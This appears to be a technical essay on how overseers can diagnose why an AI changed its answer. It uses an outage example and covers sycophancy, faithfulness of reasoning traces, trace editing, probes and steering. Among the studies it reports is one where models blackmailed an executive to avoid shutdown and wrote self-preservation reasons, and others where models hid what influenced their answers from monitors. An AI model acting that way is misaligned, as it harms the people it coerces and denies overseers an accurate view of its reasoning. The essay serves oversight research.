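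Atwell and colleagues deal with this by adding a control. They asked models for the probability of an outcome given some evidence, then asked again after adding that a named third party expected the outcome, and again after adding that the user did. The step from no opinion to the third party's opinion shows what an opinion is worth to the model. The step from the third party to the user shows the effect of who holds it. The questions concerned how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture. The paper reports the changes in log odds, which convert to these typical factors on the odds:

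| Model | Third party's opinion, compared with none | User's opinion, compared with a third party's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

Every model moved further when the opinion was the user's than when it was a third party's. In the outage, Claude Haiku's factor would raise 0.46 only to 0.48, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama's would raise it to 0.62. GPT-4o mini moved mostly because someone had given an opinion, and it made hardly any difference whose it was. These models are small by current standards, so the table is a better guide to the method than to what a frontier model would do.

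Atwell and colleagues also compared each answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods. The user's opinion generally increased the error when a model had already moved too far towards the outcome, and usually reduced it when the model had moved too little. This can mislead an overseer who relies on the residual alone. Suppose an AI that updates too little answers 0.37 when the log supports 0.46, and adding the engineer's opinion raises its answer to 0.46. The residual is then zero, and the overseer needs a branch without the opinion to see that the AI reached 0.46 by agreeing with the engineer.

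In a harsher BeliefTrack test, Xu and colleagues ran pairs of conversations with identical evidence, but added remarks favouring a wrong hypothesis to one conversation in each pair. The remarks were praise, confident assertions or time pressure. Qwen3.5-9B got the plain version right but the other version wrong in 84% of rule puzzles and 95% of circuit puzzles, again counting a case if any of three runs failed. Confident assertions had the largest effect. In a pilot study with such remarks, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus made errors in 20 to 47% of 135 rule puzzles.

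In the rule puzzles, telling the model to ignore any remarks that weren't evidence only lowered the failure rate from 84% to 81%. Training it to identify the right set of hypotheses lowered the rate to 19%, even though the training examples contained no such remarks. An overseer who wants to know what the AI would say without the engineer's opinion should therefore delete the opinion from a branch rather than just ask the AI to disregard it.

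### Treating a framing as testimony

In one of BeliefTrack's remarks, a speaker claims to be certain which hypothesis is correct. Coming from a colleague, that claim would be evidence. It is right to treat it as noise in these puzzles because the readings have already ruled out the suggested hypothesis, and the rules of the puzzle make the readings certain. Evidence in a real log is seldom so conclusive. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to filter out social cues may also miss legitimate corrections.

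The two-by-two experiment measures how far the framing moves the AI, but the overseer still has to work out whether the framing is evidence and how far it should move the AI. An opinion has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence. If this engineer blamed a software update in 80% of the past outages that updates caused and in 40% of the rest, the opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2. Together, the opinion and the log justify raising the AI's probability from 0.30 to 0.63, which leaves a factor of 1.5 in the AI's odds unexplained.

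This calculation counts the opinion in full, which is correct only if the engineer had grounds other than the log. If the engineer formed the opinion by reading the same log, the AI already has that evidence, and 0.46 is still about right. The overseer should ask what the engineer knew that the AI didn't. When the overseer uses Atwell and colleagues' control, the third party should have the same job and access as the engineer, because an engineer who was on duty overnight may deserve more trust than a named stranger.

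The new assignment's weight as evidence can be calculated in the same way. If the company ordered a review of the release team after 10 of 20 outages caused by updates and after 10 of 40 other outages, the assignment has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.25, or 2. The full factor of 3 would be justified only if reviews were three times as common after outages caused by updates as after other outages. If the review was scheduled before the outage, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it supports no change.

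Testimony about a rate needs one more step, because later events can show that the source was wrong. Li and colleagues give a formula for a source that is right with probability r and otherwise uninformative. Suppose a manager with an r of 0.95 says that faulty updates cause 25% of outages. Before seeing any outages, the AI should expect a rate of 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 0.26. If updates then cause k of the next m outages, the probability that the manager was right becomes

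ρ = rL / [rL + (1 − r)B]

L = s^k × (1 − s)^(m − k) is the probability of that exact sequence of outages if the stated rate s is correct. B is the sequence's average probability if every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. If updates cause 4 of the next 16 outages, ρ rises from 0.95 to 0.99. If they cause 12, ρ falls to about 0.01, and the AI should expect a rate of about 0.72.

An AI that treats a statement as testimony should therefore discount an unreliable source from the start, and abandon even a reliable one when the evidence clearly contradicts it. Li and colleagues tested for both responses by describing the source as right in either 95% or 55% of past cases. Of six models, only Qwen3-32B showed both responses when asked for the expected number of heads.

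An overseer can apply the same idea to the new assignment. In one branch, the engineer explains that a rota picks a team for review at random each month and picked the release team this month, so the assignment carries no information about the outage. If the AI's answer falls from 0.72 to 0.46, it had been treating the assignment as evidence, and the overseer can check the weight it gave the assignment against the company's records. If the answer stays at 0.72, the AI is responding to the role itself.

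## Checking the reasoning trace

Varying the log and the assignment shows how much each one changes the AI's answer, but not why. The overseer may be able to tell from the reasoning trace whether the AI noticed a fact in the log, corrected an earlier mistake, or took its new role as a hint.

The overseer first has to establish whether they have the full reasoning trace, a summary, or only the explanation in the final answer, because a summary can leave out the passage that matters. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the oversight features of AI companies' products, found in May 2026 that OpenAI showed customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that some Anthropic models returned none by default.

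### Marking the passages

The overseer takes the traces behind both answers, splits them into passages of a sentence or two, and gives each relevant passage one of six marks:

| Mark | What the AI does in the passage | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | Cites something that entered the context after the first answer | Evidence-driven update |
| Likelihood | States how probable the evidence is under a hypothesis, or how common a cause is | Evidence-driven update if the figure matches the record, model revision if it doesn't |
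| New hypothesis | Considers a cause that it had not considered before | Awareness growth |
| Changed question | Answers a different question from the one it answered before | Framing |
| Corrected derivation | Fixes a mistake in its reasoning about old facts | Further reasoning |
| Deference | Adopts someone's view, or what it thinks someone wants | Testimony or a reporting change |

Researchers sort traces in similar ways. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of how language models judge paradoxical sentences, reduced each trace to two to six ordered steps and labeled the steps from a fixed list. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a language model to sort 5,640 traces into categories, because two models can produce identical text through different reasoning.

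The marks are most useful alongside the size and timing of the change:

1. Ask someone who doesn't know the two answers to mark the passages, so that the size of the change can't influence the marks.
2. Check every fact, figure and correction against the records.
3. Cut the trace before the first passage and after each marked one, and ask for the probability at each point in a separate branch.
4. Convert each movement into a factor on the odds, and compare it with what the passage can support.

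Here are two invented traces that both end at 0.72. In trace A, the AI corrects a mistake:

| Passage | Mark | Answer if the trace stops here |
|---|---|---|
| (Nothing written yet) | | 0.30 |
| "The log shows an error in the component that the update changed." | New fact | 0.46 |
| "I misread the time zone in the deployment record. The update went live two minutes before the first alert, not an hour before." | Corrected derivation | 0.72 |

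In trace B, the AI responds to its new role:

| Passage | Mark | Answer if the trace stops here |
|---|---|---|
| (Nothing written yet) | | 0.30 |
| "The log shows an error in the component that the update changed." | New fact | 0.46 |
| "I am reviewing the release team, so what matters is what they could have prevented." | Changed question | 0.60 |
| "The engineer seems to think the update is to blame." | Deference | 0.72 |

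In both traces, the AI cites the log and doubles the odds, as the recorded likelihoods allow. An overseer who only checked whether the AI had cited evidence would accept both. In trace A, the correction triples the odds. The overseer can check the time zone, then ask whether a two-minute gap, relative to an hour's gap, really is three times as probable if the update is at fault as if it isn't. In trace B, the odds also triple, but without any further fact about the servers. What the team could have prevented is a different question from what caused the outage, and the engineer's opinion may rest on the same log.

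The last two passages of trace B multiply the odds by about 1.75 and 1.7. Both factors are close to the noise floor of 1.5 for single answers, so the overseer should average several runs at each cut.

Real traces will match the numbers less neatly. The answer may change at a passage too weak to justify the change, or where there is no marked passage. If the AI already answers 0.72 before writing anything, none of the passages produced the change, however good their reasons are.

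### Why a trace is testimony

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Traces are not guaranteed to be faithful, and developers often reward a model only for its answer. Young (2026) notes in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that such rewards put no direct pressure on the quality of the trace. An overseer should therefore treat a trace like a witness statement, which can be honest and detailed but still wrong about causes.

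One kind of error in a reasoning trace is to give a reason that had little influence on the decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four models in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The models sometimes blackmailed the executive, and their traces included sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences made almost no difference to whether the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect. The researchers conclude only that the sentences about self-preservation did little to produce the decision, not that the models lack a drive for self-preservation.

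A trace can also omit something that influenced the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) examined the activations of five small models and found that concepts supporting an answer didn't always appear in the trace.

### Removing a stated reason

To test whether an answer depends on a stated reason, the overseer can remove the reason and let the AI carry on from that point:

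1. Cut the trace just before the passage.
2. Let the AI continue from there many times. Macar and colleagues used 100 continuations per sentence.
3. Set aside the continuations in which the same reason comes back in other words.
4. Compare the remaining answers with those from continuations that keep the passage.

Suppose the overseer does this with the passage about reviewing the release team. If the answers average 0.71 with the passage and 0.48 without it, the passage affects the answers. If they average 0.71 either way, it doesn't, but the assignment itself may still affect them because it remains in the context.

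Step 3 is necessary because models often return to an idea after someone deletes it. In the blackmail scenario, the sentences about survival stopped reappearing after one to four attempts to delete them, while other kinds of sentence were harder to remove. But discarding continuations can bias the comparison. An AI that is going to answer 0.46 for some other reason is less likely to mention the review, so the continuations that don't mention it may have lower answers anyway. The overseer should report the averages both with and without the discarded continuations.

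Altering a reason is harder than deleting it. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the blackmail rate barely changed. The effects were much larger, in some cases eliminating blackmail, when they generated several continuations and chose one in which the model expressed the same thought in its own words. So if the overseer types "the review has no bearing on the cause" into the trace and the answer stays at 0.72, the review may still be affecting it. A better test is to look for a continuation in which the AI makes that point itself.

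Cruder tests check whether the answer depends on the trace at all. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the trace with an ellipsis, or introduced a mistake that implied the opposite answer. An answer that survives both changes probably didn't depend on the trace, though that isn't necessarily a fault. *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an AI agent to begin its reasoning by denying that humans are changing the climate, and the agent's final answer was almost identical to its original one. The paper takes this as proof that the trace only justified a conclusion the agent had already reached, but the agent was also right to return to a well-supported answer after being given a false premise.

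An AI might behave differently if it noticed that someone had edited its reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four open-weight models that their traces might have been altered. The models usually detected changes with accuracy modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, even when half the trace was missing. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. Irrelevant insertions were easier to spot. On one set of exam questions, models that knew about an insertion found the right step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time.

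Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models because their interfaces don't let customers supply an edited trace. Many overseers will face the same restriction and will have to remove the log or the assignment from the conversation instead.

### Influences that the AI doesn't mention

Removing passages from a trace can't reveal an influence that the trace never mentions. To look for such influences, Macar and colleagues gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and collected 40 traces in which the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. After each sentence of a trace, they copied the text up to that point into a conversation without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times.

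The model chose the hinted answer more often as the pasted part got longer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had affected many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues describe this as real but biased reasoning, which makes it hard to point to one false statement.

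An overseer can do the same with the outage. Suppose the AI reaches 0.72 as a reviewer but never mentions the review in its trace. The overseer pastes that trace into a branch that has the log but not the review assignment. If the AI still answers 0.72, the assignment worked mainly by shaping the reasoning. If it answers 0.46, the assignment affected the final answer more directly.

Comparing many traces can also reveal a bias that no single trace shows. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates with identical résumés but different names. The model almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, yet differences in which statements it wrote accounted, on average, for an estimated 77.5% of the gap between candidates with stereotypically Black female and White male names. The estimate comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence than the pasted traces. For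 the outage, the overseer could collect 100 traces with the assignment and 100 without. If the AI mentions the release team's past mistakes in 60 of the traces with the assignment and 15 of those without, the assignment is changing which facts the AI considers.

### Opposite answers with similar reasoning

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked whether a model's reasoning changes when its answer does. The study used 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, and paired each with a document giving a plausible wrong answer. It tested eight models, counting versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without extended reasoning separately.

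The main comparison used two of the study's four kinds of prompt. In one, the conversation already contained the model's answer to the question without the document, and the user then presented the document as a source they had found. In the other, the model received a single message with instructions to answer from its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. On the obscure questions, in 71 pairs, the same model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

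Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" from the reasoning traces, then used a program to score how similar the two traces in each pair were. The average similarity was 0.784 for pairs with opposite answers and 0.817 for pairs with the same answer, a statistically detectable but small difference. Random pairs of traces about different questions scored 0.140.

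One pair concerned Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document called a politician. Claude partly accepted the false claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Both times, it wrote that Seki was an astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught the guitar. The pair's similarity was 0.916.

The paper concludes that most of a reasoning trace shows what the model knows, regardless of what it decides, and that overseers should monitor the model's expressed confidence instead of its arguments. The evidence for monitoring confidence is modest. On obscure questions, the models' self-rated confidence correlated at only 0.134 with whether they had known the answer beforehand, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

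I think the similarity scores may reflect a change driven by framing, and they don't show that the model misreported its reasons. The question and the document were the same under both prompts, and only the instruction about which source to trust changed. A model that described its reasoning perfectly would list the same facts both times but weigh them differently, so its reasoning could look similar even when its verdict was the opposite. The phrases removed before scoring were also the ones most likely to reveal the framing. An overseer using the six marks would keep "based on my knowledge" and examine it closely.

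Other features of the study make the scores hard to interpret. The prompts differed in format as well as instruction, since only one included an earlier answer from the model. Scores of this kind also depend heavily on subject matter, so "he is a politician" and "he is not a politician" can score as nearly alike.

Each model has only 3 to 13 pairs. Only GPT-4o, with 12 pairs, showed a reliable difference, and its opposite-answer pairs were 0.132 less similar than its same-answer pairs. In the GPT-4o pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, the output contained definite facts under one prompt and an admission of ignorance under the other. For the three models with visible internal reasoning, the reasoning differed more between opposite answers (a similarity of 0.709) than the explanation shown to the user did (0.787). This comparison is based on 23 pairs, and Gemini accounts for most of the effect.

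A stronger test would change the facts and keep the instruction fixed. In the outage, the overseer could give the reviewing AI a log that points to a failed disk. If the AI's account of the evidence barely changes, the trace is a poor guide to what the AI inferred from the log.

### When the answer depends on the written reasoning

How much a reasoning trace affects a model's answer depends partly on how hard the task is. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, and made it continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems.

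Because the errors differed between these tasks, Jia and Mu also tried the same kind of numerical error on harder arithmetic. The model followed it 64.5% of the time. Difficulty had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed errors much less often, and its rates didn't rise steadily with difficulty.

The exact rates are uncertain. Two people checked a random sample and found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The rates they found for exam questions and arithmetic were lower, at 15% and zero, so the ordering held. It was much harder for an AI judge to tell whether the model had ignored an error or corrected it. The share of recoveries that the judge classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on its instructions. An overseer who uses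 an AI to label traces should therefore compare a sample of its labels with a person's.

These were small models, but the result suggests what to expect in the outage. A capable AI can easily combine a prior of 0.30 with a likelihood ratio of 2, and may reach 0.46 whatever it writes. If it has to reconcile ten conflicting logs, its answer is more likely to depend on the steps it writes, so a mistake in one step is more likely to affect the diagnosis.

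It also matters whether the overseer reads the trace or the explanation in the answer. Young gave 12 open-weight models questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which they chose the hinted wrong answer. Keywords related to the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The trace-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

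Models mentioned deferring to a professor in both the trace and the final explanation in 58.8% of such cases, the highest rate for any type of hint. When the hint involved improperly obtained information, keywords appeared only in the trace in 62.7% of cases. So an overseer who sees only the final explanation may find some deference but will miss many other influences.

The keyword method is rough. A trace is much longer than an answer, so it is more likely to contain a word like "source" or "pattern" by accident, and the method would miss a paraphrase of the hint in either text. Young also counted every hinted wrong answer as influenced by the hint, though a model might have chosen some of them without it.

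Developers can train models to write more informative traces. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had a model answer questions with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second model read the trace from one version and predicted the answer to the other. They rewarded traces that led to correct predictions and had the model rewrite the ones that didn't. The training raised a score for detecting the influence of cues by about 35 points, but predictions about more general changes to the question improved by only 2 points. The gains also didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer. An AI trained this way might admit to following an engineer who blamed the update, but not to following one who ruled it out.

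Hase and Potts trained the model to be open about relying on cues, not to stop relying on them. Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that rewarding traces for being informative about the model's output makes the traces more consistent with that output. Consistency makes the answer easier to predict, but a trace can agree with an answer and still omit what led to it.

An overseer can use the prediction test without training anything. They show one colleague the trace behind the 0.72 answer and ask what the AI would have answered without the new assignment. A second colleague makes the same prediction from the answer alone. The overseer then runs the AI without the assignment and compares both predictions with the result. If the colleague with the trace does no better over a dozen such cases, the traces contain little usable information about what changes the AI's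 answers.

Traces may become less useful as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better initial training helps models reason without writing it down, and predicts that this will make their traces harder to monitor. An overseer who has found an AI's traces informative should therefore repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the version.

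## Checking the model's internal state

Someone with access to a language model's weights can examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for every token. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes some of these numbers and returns a probability. In the outage example, a probe could estimate, at any point between the AI's two answers, how likely it is to end up blaming the software update. Probes can help show whether the AI's internal answer changed along with its stated one, when it changed, and whether the change spread to beliefs that the log doesn't cover.

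### How to train a probe

A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces thousands of numbers for every token. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe a standard way to train a probe on them:

1. Collect several thousand statements, about half of them true.
2. Run each statement through the model and save the activations for its last word at one of the later layers. Information only flows forward through the text, so the activations for the first word can't reflect the rest of the sentence.
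3. Adjust the probe until it returns numbers near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones.
4. Test it on statements about a subject that was absent from the training set.

The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, which amounts to finding a direction in activation space along which the two groups separate.

What a probe measures depends on its labels. Labelling statements as true or false produces a truth probe, while labelling them with the model's later answers produces a probe that tracks those answers, right or wrong. The second kind is usually more useful for explaining a move from 0.30 to 0.72, because the overseer wants to know the AI's view even where it is mistaken. To train one, the overseer could run the AI on several hundred past or invented outages, label each with the AI's final verdict, and keep some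 outages out of the training set. Holding out whole outages is important because passages about the same outage share names and details that a probe could memorise.

### Updates with a known right answer

Artificial processes show what a verified internal update looks like, because researchers can say exactly what the AI should believe at each step. Nobody can do that for each word of the log in a real outage.

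Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the idea with a process that cycles through three positions. It always produces a 0 at the first and a 1 at the second, and at the third it produces either digit at random. An observer who knows these rules but not the current position starts with 1/3 on each. Suppose the next digit is a 1. The process was either at the second position, with probability 1/3, or at the third and happened to produce a 1, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The observer should therefore give 2/3 to the process now being at the third position and 1/3 to its being back at the first. In general,

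new belief = (old belief × T) / (sum of the entries of old belief × T)

where T is a table giving, for each pair of positions, the probability of producing the observed digit and moving from one to the other.

Different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. An observer who has seen nothing gives the next digit a 50% chance of being a 1, and so does an observer who has just seen a 0 and then a 1 and is now certain that a random digit comes next. A network could in principle store only the prediction.

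Shai and colleagues trained small networks on other processes of this kind, then used linear regression to look for the correct beliefs in the activations. For one process, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the regression recovered the same fractal from the activations. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but it disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input. A second process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The information about beliefs was spread across several layers, so a probe of the final layer alone would have missed it.

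Ordinary language models do something similar with processes they were not trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, 30 of which they had designed themselves. They fitted linear probes to 1,000 late positions in each string and tested them on 4,000 others. The best layer gave an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and probes for shuffled or random beliefs failed. When the researchers put an unrelated belief into the part of the activations that the probes had identified, the model's predictions became much worse, which suggests that the model was using that part.

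These results make it reasonable to look for updates inside a language model, but they don't validate a probe for outages, where the overseer has no exact beliefs to use as labels. The probes also recovered much less detail at the beginning of each string, when the model was still inferring what kind of process had produced it. The same may happen when an AI starts reading an unfamiliar log.

### When the answer forms

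A reasoning trace can give the impression that an AI is weighing a question that it has in effect already settled. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using multiple-choice questions. They estimated the final answer at each point in the trace by three methods:

- **An attention probe** reads the activations of all the tokens so far and learns which of them to give the most weight. The researchers trained it on traces cut at random points, labelled with the model's final answer. Ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than guessing, probably because no single token reliably carries the answer.
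- **A forced answer** comes from cutting the trace and making the model choose at once.
- **A text monitor** is another language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reads the partial trace and reports which answer it has settled on, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers usually matched the final answer from early in the trace, well before the monitor could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

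Boppana and colleagues quantified this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy changed over the course of the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between these slopes was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. A value near zero means that the two accuracies changed at about the same rate. The gap between easier and harder questions was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. These figures are differences in slope, so 0.417 doesn't mean that 41.7% of the reasoning was for show.

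A probe trained to predict the final answer might succeed early because the answer is predictable, even if the model hasn't settled on it. The forced answers make this less likely, since they come from the model itself and gave nearly the same slope differences as the probe for DeepSeek-R1 (0.505 and 0.010). When the researchers ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they also kept 97% of the original accuracy on the easier questions and used 68% fewer tokens.

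They then examined the moments when a model writes that it has made a mistake, wants to reconsider, or has suddenly realised something. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces on the easier questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These moments made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. Such a moment is therefore some sign that the model was uncertain at some point in the trace.

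A written "aha" moment is much weaker evidence that the internal answer changed at that moment. The researchers counted a shift whenever the leading answer's probability changed by 20% between consecutive steps, and looked for "aha" moments within ten steps. On the easier questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as at other times, but this pattern disappeared on the harder questions. For GPT-OSS, the written moment tended to come before the internal shift. Changing the window or the threshold altered the results substantially.

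In the outage, the overseer should therefore plot the probe's readings against the trace rather than rely on phrases like "I misread the time zone". The correction probably mattered if the reading rises from 0.46 to 0.72 around that passage in several runs.

### A changed prior or new evidence

A probe shows that something changed but not whether new evidence changed it. Steering can help here, because it lets a researcher move the activations without adding any text. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, start from Bayes' rule in its logarithmic form:

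log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

They propose that steering shifts the first term and that examples in the context build up the second. Their full equation is

log odds = (b + a × m) + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the log prior odds without steering, m is the steering strength, and a is the effect of steering per unit of strength. N is the number of examples, γ sets how much they count, and α sets how quickly the effect of each further example shrinks. If α were zero, every example would count equally, but fitting the models required a positive α.

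Suppose b is −4, a and γ are both 1, and α is 0.5. Without steering, the odds become even after 16 examples, because 16^0.5 is 4. With one unit of steering it takes 9 examples, and with two units only 4. The model's behaviour changes quickly near even odds, so a small amount of steering can make a large difference there.

The main tests used yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say things that fit a particular personality, preceded by up to 128 questions answered in that personality. To find the steering direction, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracted one average from the other. For Llama-3.1-8B, the equation's predictions at steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The researchers also tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

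The equation describes average behaviour better than individual answers, and it covers only cases with two alternatives. Steering usually worked in just one or a few layers, broke down at high strengths, and had no clear effect in some other models. The equation's fit also doesn't prove that steering changes a prior, because adding a fixed amount to the log odds only when the model reports its answer would produce the same curve.

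An overseer could apply the method to the new assignment by averaging, over many outages, the difference the assignment makes to the activations, then adding that average to branches that don't mention the assignment. If this triples the odds both with and without the log, the added difference acts like a changed prior. To rule out a reporting change, the overseer still has to ask whether the AI now expects a rollback to work.

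A steered belief may also be much less durable than a real one. Li and colleagues added a steering vector once, at the end of a record of coin tosses. This changed the model's prediction as much as a different record would have. They then showed the model sixteen new tosses. Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of the steered content and Qwen3-8B at most 24%, while both kept over 40% of what they had taken from a real record. A neutral passage of the same length left the steered belief in place, so the loss came from the new evidence. Qwen3.8-27B instead kept 40% of the steered content and 29% of the real record's.

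These findings are compatible with the equation, because Bigelow and colleagues kept their steering on while the model read the examples. When Li and colleagues did the same, new evidence didn't remove the effect either. Steering resembles a changed prior while it stays on, but applying it once may change only the answer. The overseer should therefore give the same new clue to the steered branch and the branch with the real assignment, and check whether their answers still agree.

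Another approach is to train separate probes for the prior, the update and the posterior. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this with their flight-recommending versions of Gemma-2 9B. In the version trained on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations, all three quantities became readable in the middle layers. In principle, such probes could show directly whether an AI had changed its prior or responded to new evidence. However, training them required knowing the ideal assistant's beliefs at every step.

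The same study shows that a probe can find information that the model isn't using. The researchers replaced part of the activations with an average pattern for a particular taste, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant scored 0.77, where chance is 0.5, and random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The version trained on users' true choices scored only 0.52, although probes could read beliefs in it too. Even in the higher-scoring version, the belief remained readable in the upper layers, where altering it no longer affected the recommendation.

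### Whether the change stayed local

A change is local if it affects only the beliefs that the log is relevant to. Probes can check this because they can track several beliefs at once. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a language model read stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. Linear probes given only the activations from the story text predicted these ratings well. When the researchers steered the model towards one emotion, its ratings for related emotions also changed, in ways they could predict from how close together the model placed the emotions. Steering that seems to target one belief can therefore shift related beliefs too.

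For the outage, the overseer could train separate probes for the cause, the rollback, the release team's checklist and last night's backup. A log showing an error in the updated component should change only the first two readings. If the checklist reading falls as well, the AI's new role is a more likely explanation than the log. If all four readings change, the probes may partly measure the tone of the conversation.

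### When a truth probe flips

The readings of a probe trained at the start of a conversation may mean something different later on. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's readings reversed too, so it had been tracking something closer to "the answer expected here" than to truth.

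The researchers retrained the probe with opposite-day conversations included, so that it had to learn a direction that stayed correct in both settings. They tested the retrained probe on two conversations, one in which an AI discusses its own consciousness and one in which it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The direction still separated true from false answers about general facts, but it inverted for questions about the topic of each conversation, putting false answers on the "true" side.

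Gemma did not write these conversations. The researchers replayed existing scripts as though the model had said its lines, and a conversation that Gemma did produce had similar effects. In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and the readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. The readings changed much less when a science-fiction story introduced similar ideas.

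This looks more like a change of role than a response to evidence. A replayed script contains no new facts about chakras, and nothing the model learned could justify reversing its view every time the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues favour this interpretation, though they tested few conversations and didn't establish the mechanism. They also measured the activations after giving the model an answer, so they couldn't show that this direction influences which answer the model chooses.

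The result undermines the idea that a fixed truth probe could catch an AI saying something it internally treats as false. In the chakra conversation, Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, and the probe's readings for these questions also reversed. An overseer comparing the model's answers with the probe's readings would have found that they agreed. Similarly, if the AI says 0.72 when acting as a reviewer and a probe's reading matches, the role may simply have affected both. Steering has the same problem, since Lampinen and colleagues found that one intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

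The overseer can check for this by including general facts and questions about the outage in the same test, and by asking the AI to return to finding the cause. If the reading for the update then falls from 0.72 back to 0.46 with no change in the evidence, the role caused the higher reading.

### Do probes find beliefs at all?

The more basic objection is that a probe might be detecting something that tends to accompany a belief, rather than the belief itself. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b using statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes were right 81 to 83% of the time on scientific facts, which the researchers had left out of the training. When the researchers negated some of those facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy dropped to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing. Even after they added the original facts and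 a set of negated statements about companies to the training, accuracy reached only 53 to 60%.

A probe that detected the model's judgment of truth should have worked on statements containing "not". These probes had apparently learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training statements. More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but the probe could still rely on another such feature. For example, a probe trained on past outages might learn to detect logs that mention a recent deployment. It would then appear to register a belief about the update whenever the word "deployment" appeared.

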